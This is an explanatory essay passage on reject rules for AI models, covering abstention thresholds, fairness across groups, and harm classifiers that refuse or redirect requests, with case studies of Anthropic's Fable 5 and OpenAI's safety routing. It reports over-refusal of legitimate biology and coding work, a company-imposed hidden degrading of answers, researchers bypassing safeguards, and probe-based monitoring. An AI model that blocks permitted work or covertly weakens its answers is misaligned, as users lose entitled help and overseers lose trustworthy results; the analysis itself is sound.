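This makes a model's status an unreliable basis for a reject rule unless the operator tests the exact prompt it will use, on both valid and flawed requests. A separate assessor avoids this problem because its estimate doesn't depend on how the model has to report its answer.

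### Lost answers and extra work

Once a reject rule is in use, its mistakes are hard to see. Somebody may notice if the clinic accepts a bad list, but if it rejects a note that the model would have handled correctly, there is no list to check. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem in decisions about people, where the true outcome is often known only for the people the decision-maker accepts. Running the model in the background on a sample of rejected requests, as in monitoring, can reveal some of the correct answers that were lost.

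Rejected requests also create work. If the clinic had 1,000 notes a day and rejected 21.5% of them, as the GPT-3 rule did, the pharmacist would get 215 lists a day. At five minutes each, they would take about 18 hours. A small change in the threshold can require another employee or leave patients waiting.

These are also the hardest notes, so the pharmacist will probably make more mistakes on them than on average notes. If the pharmacist gets 15% of them wrong, rejecting a note costs $2.00 + 0.15 × $10 = $3.50, and the strong model's threshold falls from 0.82 to 1 − (3.50 − 0.20)/10 = 0.67. A clinic that used the pharmacist's average error rate would send too many hard notes to the pharmacist.

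People also need time to take over. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues warn that keeping a driver ready to take the wheel in difficult conditions can make things worse if the driver can't recognise those conditions early enough. Rejecting a trip before departure avoids this problem. If an agent is stopped partway through a task, however, the person taking over may first have to understand the unfinished work.

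### When rejections fall unevenly

A reject rule can raise average accuracy but do little for some groups, or even harm them. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five image and text datasets, using classifiers that reject an input when their confidence is low. They chose data containing a clue that usually points to the right answer but sometimes misleads. For example, chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lungs often show a chest tube, the usual treatment. A classifier that relies on the tube will miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and who may not have been treated yet.

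Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers rejected more inputs. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, rejecting half of the inputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier rejected more.

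Jones and colleagues explain this with a number called the margin, which is the classifier's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. With a confidence threshold τ, accuracy on the accepted inputs is

P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)].

The table applies this formula, with a threshold of 1, to three invented groups whose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

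| Accuracy with no rejections | Accuracy on accepted inputs | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 60% | 68% | 33% |
| 31% | 18% | 38% |

Rejection removes the inputs with margins near zero, which leaves mostly confident successes in the first group and mostly confident mistakes in the third. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, stricter thresholds raise a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lower it if it starts below.

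These were ordinary classifiers, not language models with a separate assessor. An assessor trained on outside grades could avoid the worst case by learning that the model does badly on a group. But the assessor can be just as overconfident if the group is rare in its training data or if its features don't distinguish the group from others. If it does learn the difference, it will reject that group's requests more often.

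Whether more frequent rejection harms a group depends on what happens to the rejected requests. For example, a model might do badly on notes written in Spanish. If the clinic sends most of those notes to a careful pharmacist, the patients may get better lists than everyone else, though later. If the clinic declines the notes, the patients get no lists. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention is not a neutral fix, because uncertainty is often concentrated in groups with little training data and the person who takes over has to decide without the model's help.

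As a remedy, Jones and colleagues tried to make classifiers perform more equally across groups before adding a reject rule. They trained the classifiers to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst. Rejection then consistently improved performance on the worst group, at a rate similar to the average improvement, although small gaps remained on two datasets. This method requires a group label for each training example, which developers often don't have.

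Later work gives little reason to expect a reject rule to make outcomes fair by itself. The benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstaining reduced errors but did not make outcomes more balanced between demographic groups. On five of its six measures of fairness, the best methods did not abstain. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that most methods compare only broad groups and can miss differences between smaller ones. It proposes withholding a yes-or-no prediction only when the data are sufficient to rule out both answers for a subgroup, so a subgroup isn't rejected merely for being small.

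The clinic should record the share of notes rejected and the error rate on accepted notes for every group it can identify, because groups with equal rejection rates can have very unequal error rates, and vice versa. It should also record how long patients whose notes are rejected wait.

### What to tell and offer a rejected user

When a request is rejected, the user should at least be told that the model did not attempt it because failure was expected. Otherwise the user may think the request broke a rule, as with a safety refusal, or that no AI model could handle it.

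The most useful next step depends on why the model would fail. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, concludes that systems that predict failure should also predict its cause. A service can't identify the cause from a single low estimate, but it often has other evidence.

| Likely cause | Evidence | What to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A required detail is absent | A question asking for it |
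| Impossible request | A separate feasibility check fails | An explanation of the conflict, and any parts that are still valid |
| Weak model | Another model has a high estimate | That model, with its price |
| Hard request | Every model has a low estimate | A person, with an expected waiting time |
| Inconsistent model | Repeated runs on similar requests give different results | Several attempts, if a reliable check exists |

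The valid parts can be very useful. In Yang and Wang's first test of separate statuses, each time Opus 5 rejected the one impossible quantity, it got the other three right. The clinic could similarly list the current drugs it is sure of and mark the uncertain entries for the pharmacist. It would first have to test how well the model does on each part, because a partial list that looks complete would be dangerous.

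If the predictor uses readable features, such as ADeLe's demand levels, the service can also explain the rejection. The explanation should cite the features that lowered the estimate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people they would prefer not to serve. This is harder if the service has to give a specific reason and a person reviews the rejection.

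If a wrong answer would only waste the user's time, the service can also warn the user and let them run the model anyway. These runs would reveal some of the correct answers that the reject rule prevents, although the users who choose to run the model are not a random sample. The clinic should not offer this choice for drug lists, because a mistake would harm the patient rather than the user.

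## Rejecting or redirecting requests because harm is expected

A low estimate of success keeps a request away from a model that would do it badly, but a harmful request may be more dangerous when the model would do it well. In a test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, models tried to turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. A router that maximised predicted success would send such a request to Mythos 5, although Opus 4.8 would be much safer.

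The loss also falls on different people. If the clinic's model leaves out a drug, the clinic and the patient both want to know. Someone who gets help with a cyberattack has no reason to complain, and the victims never see the conversation. User ratings, which some routers learn from, are therefore a poor measure of this kind of harm, and harmful answers may even be rated highly.

### Why most flagged requests are harmless

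Harmful requests are rare, so even a very accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will stop 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in eleven of the requests it stops will be harmful.

Moving the threshold changes both numbers. The table assumes that the classifier's scores for harmful and harmless requests follow two normal distributions with the same spread, placed so that the third row matches the example.

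| Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests stopped | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 60 | 40 | 10 | 86% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 19 | 100 | 45% |
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| 5% | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |

This classifier has an AUROC above 0.99, far better than the success predictors for language models, and it still can't avoid the problem.

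Going from the third row to the fourth stops four more harmful requests and 3,996 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 false alarms for each additional harmful request. By the expected-cost rule, this is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is more than about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A rude joke probably isn't that bad, but help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people is.

A harmless user loses less from a false alarm if the request is redirected to a weaker model instead of refused. Suppose a good answer is worth $1 to that user and the weaker model's answer is worth $0.90. Refusing the request costs the user $1, while redirecting it costs $0.10. If the weaker model gives no dangerous help, the stricter threshold is worthwhile once a harmful answer costs more than about $100, compared with $1,000 when requests are refused.

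### Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities in order to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic considered this a far better experience for users than a refusal. It released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations.

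The cybersecurity screening has two stages. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the system combines the outputs of both to reach a decision. The second stage can remove many false alarms. Suppose the probe flags the 1,094 requests in the example, and the second model confirms 95% of the harmful ones but only 10% of the harmless ones. The system then stops 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and the second model reads only about 1% of the traffic.

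In a test of attacks on browser software, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Flagging an attempt often required evidence from later turns, so the safeguards did not predict harm from the opening request alone.

Anthropic's apps notify the user of a switch and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation then stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. If the user turns off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation instead. Developers using the API get a refusal by default and have to set up switching themselves. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch.

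At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts all flagged sessions, whether or not the flag was a mistake, and does not show the large differences between subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by Vals AI in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. Counting those refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. The classifiers must therefore have flagged at least 37% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

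Some users disguise harmful requests, so a classifier can miss a larger share of them than its miss rate on ordinary traffic suggests. SC Media reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of Anthropic's tests against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful attacks on more realistic ones.

### How Fable's safeguards have changed

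On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

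Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 identified in the Amazon report. The threshold should take this into account, because redirecting a request prevents only the harm that the stronger model would add. If Opus 4.8 would give the same help, switching to it inconveniences harmless users without preventing any harm.

Biology was the most heavily restricted subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. This can be rational when the classifier is still crude. If one biology request in 1,000 is harmful, and answering it does more than 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, redirecting every request is better than redirecting none.

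In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology switches by about 85%. Fable 5 can now handle more everyday health questions and clinical tasks, probably including the clinic's drug lists. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

With Fable 5.1, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the improvement to a change in the rules, which allow Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws but not to write code to exploit them. Fewer flags therefore don't necessarily mean better prediction. Both percentages also describe changes, so neither measures how many harmless requests the classifiers still flag.

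More capable models can need stricter screening. Anthropic says in its Fable 5.1 system card that it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar switching for newer Opus models, such as Opus 5.5, which passes sensitive biology requests to Opus 5. According to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026), Fable 5.2 still handed sensitive requests to an Opus model in November 2026.

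### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI's safety routing can send a conversation to a more capable model instead of a weaker one. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

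The difference in direction makes sense because a person in distress is usually the one at risk, and a more capable model is less likely to harm them with a careless answer. With a cyberattack, a better answer does more damage. A single harm score would not be enough to route both kinds of request, because the choice of model also depends on whether greater ability makes the outcome better or worse.

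Later that month, OpenAI was testing the system. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch is temporary and applies to individual messages, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. The Decoder objected that users got no notice of the switch. Without notice, a user would have to suspect a switch before thinking to ask.

OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for false alarms, misses, or how often the system switches models, so outsiders can't estimate how many ordinary conversations it redirects. A false alarm does less damage here than in Fable's case if the reasoning model gives a good answer, but it still overrides the user's choice and may make them wait longer.

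OpenAI has since developed safety summaries, short notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A message that looks harmless on its own can be worrying in light of an earlier one. ChatGPT can use the notes to calm a situation or refuse a request. The added context could reduce both misses and false alarms, but OpenAI has to store sensitive information about the user to provide it, though only for a limited time.

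### Screening the request or the answer

As with predicted errors, rejecting a request before the model runs avoids both the computation and any harm the run would cause, but the request may not reveal its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Questions about such toxins can come from a drug developer or from someone planning to hurt people.

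Screening the answer can show how much dangerous detail the model has provided. It can also catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. But if the service displays the answer as the model writes it, the user may already have read some of it. Anthropic's classifiers can stop an answer partway through, and the customer pays for the part already written.

Services combine the two because each can catch what the other misses. Letting either screen block a request reduces misses but adds false alarms. In the example with 100,000 requests, suppose a second screen reads the answers and catches four of the five harmful ones that the first screen missed, but wrongly flags 1% of the remaining harmless answers. Misses then fall from five to one, while false alarms rise from 999 to about 1,990. Anthropic's second model instead checks only what the probe has flagged, which can reduce false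 alarms but add misses.

The second screen adds less protection if it tends to miss the same requests as the first. Anthropic therefore also trains the model to decline dangerous requests and analyses past traffic for patterns of misuse that a single request might not reveal.

### What to do with a flagged request

| Response | Effect on a harmless user | Effect on a harmful user | Main weakness |
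|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Gets no answer | Gets no answer | False alarms are expensive |
| Redirect | Gets another model's answer | Gets only the help that model gives | The other model may also be dangerous |
| Answer in part | Gets the safe part | Gets the safe part | The safe part may still help an attacker |
| Send to a person | Gets an answer after a delay | Gets a refusal if the reviewer recognises the harm | Slow, expensive and less private |

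Redirecting works best when the other model is good enough for most harmless users but gives little help to harmful ones. Refusal is simpler when any answer would be a problem. For example, Opus 5.5 blocks attempts to extract its internal reasoning instead of passing them to another model.

A partial answer needs a clear boundary. Under Fable 5.1's rule, programmers can find and repair flaws in source code, but requests for a working attack go to an Opus model. Some risk remains because attackers also start by finding a flaw.

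Human review is hard to provide at scale. At five minutes each, reviewing the 1,094 flagged requests in every 100,000 would take about 91 hours, and reviewers would read many private conversations. In a system that Anthropic is introducing for businesses, the customer does any human review by default. This keeps the conversations away from Anthropic's staff but relies on the customer to recognise misuse.

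People can also vet users in advance instead of reviewing individual requests. Anthropic has verification programmes that give security and life-science professionals access to models with fewer restrictions. Vetting changes the base rate of harmful requests. If only one in 100,000 requests from approved users were harmful, the classifier in the example would stop about 1,000 harmless requests and at most one harmful one. A more permissive threshold would suit these users better if the vetting is reliable.

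### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that these systems block legitimate work. Anthropic chose to flag requests that it knew were probably harmless, which mainly affects people in a few fields. Users can even be charged for a false alarm, because Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output if the classifier concerns biology, distillation or AI development. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks, and says that false alarms are least common in these categories.

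The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, replies that without the safeguards the public would have had no access to Fable, and would have got Opus all the time instead of about 5% of the time. Anthropic similarly says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. This is a good defence of an imperfect launch, since Opus was still available separately, but a weaker defence of leaving the false alarms in place. It doesn't apply to ChatGPT users whose chosen model was already available.

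Secretly downgrading answers is harder to defend. Fable 5 originally had another safeguard, which covered requests for help developing frontier language models. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable would keep answering these requests, but Anthropic would secretly make its answers less effective. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It argued that the safeguard would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms.

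Critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. A hidden downgrade may be harder for a rule-breaker to detect, but it also prevents an innocent user from noticing a false alarm, appealing or choosing another model. It would also corrupt test results, so an assessor trained on them would wrongly predict that Fable fails at tasks it can do.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues more broadly that promises about training are not enough, because a company can train a model to behave in a certain way and then change that behaviour when it runs the model. Forethought wants companies to take guarantees about how they run their models as seriously as guarantees about how they train them.

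Anthropic reversed the policy within days and apologised. It now visibly switches flagged requests of this kind to an Opus model. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. The visible switch lets users respond to a false alarm, but it doesn't settle whether a company should restrict work that could help its competitors.

Another objection to verification programmes is that they give some professionals better tools than others. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only a group of US organisations could use it, although the company was working to expand access in the US and abroad. A researcher at a large American institute may get help that an equally careful researcher elsewhere can't. However, removing the safeguards for everyone would also remove them for attackers, and restricting everyone equally would hold back vaccine research and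 software repairs. That justifies checking who gets access, but not excluding people because of their country or because they work alone. Basing access on the purpose and safety of the work would be fairer, though checking these would probably take longer and cost more for an independent researcher than for an established institution.
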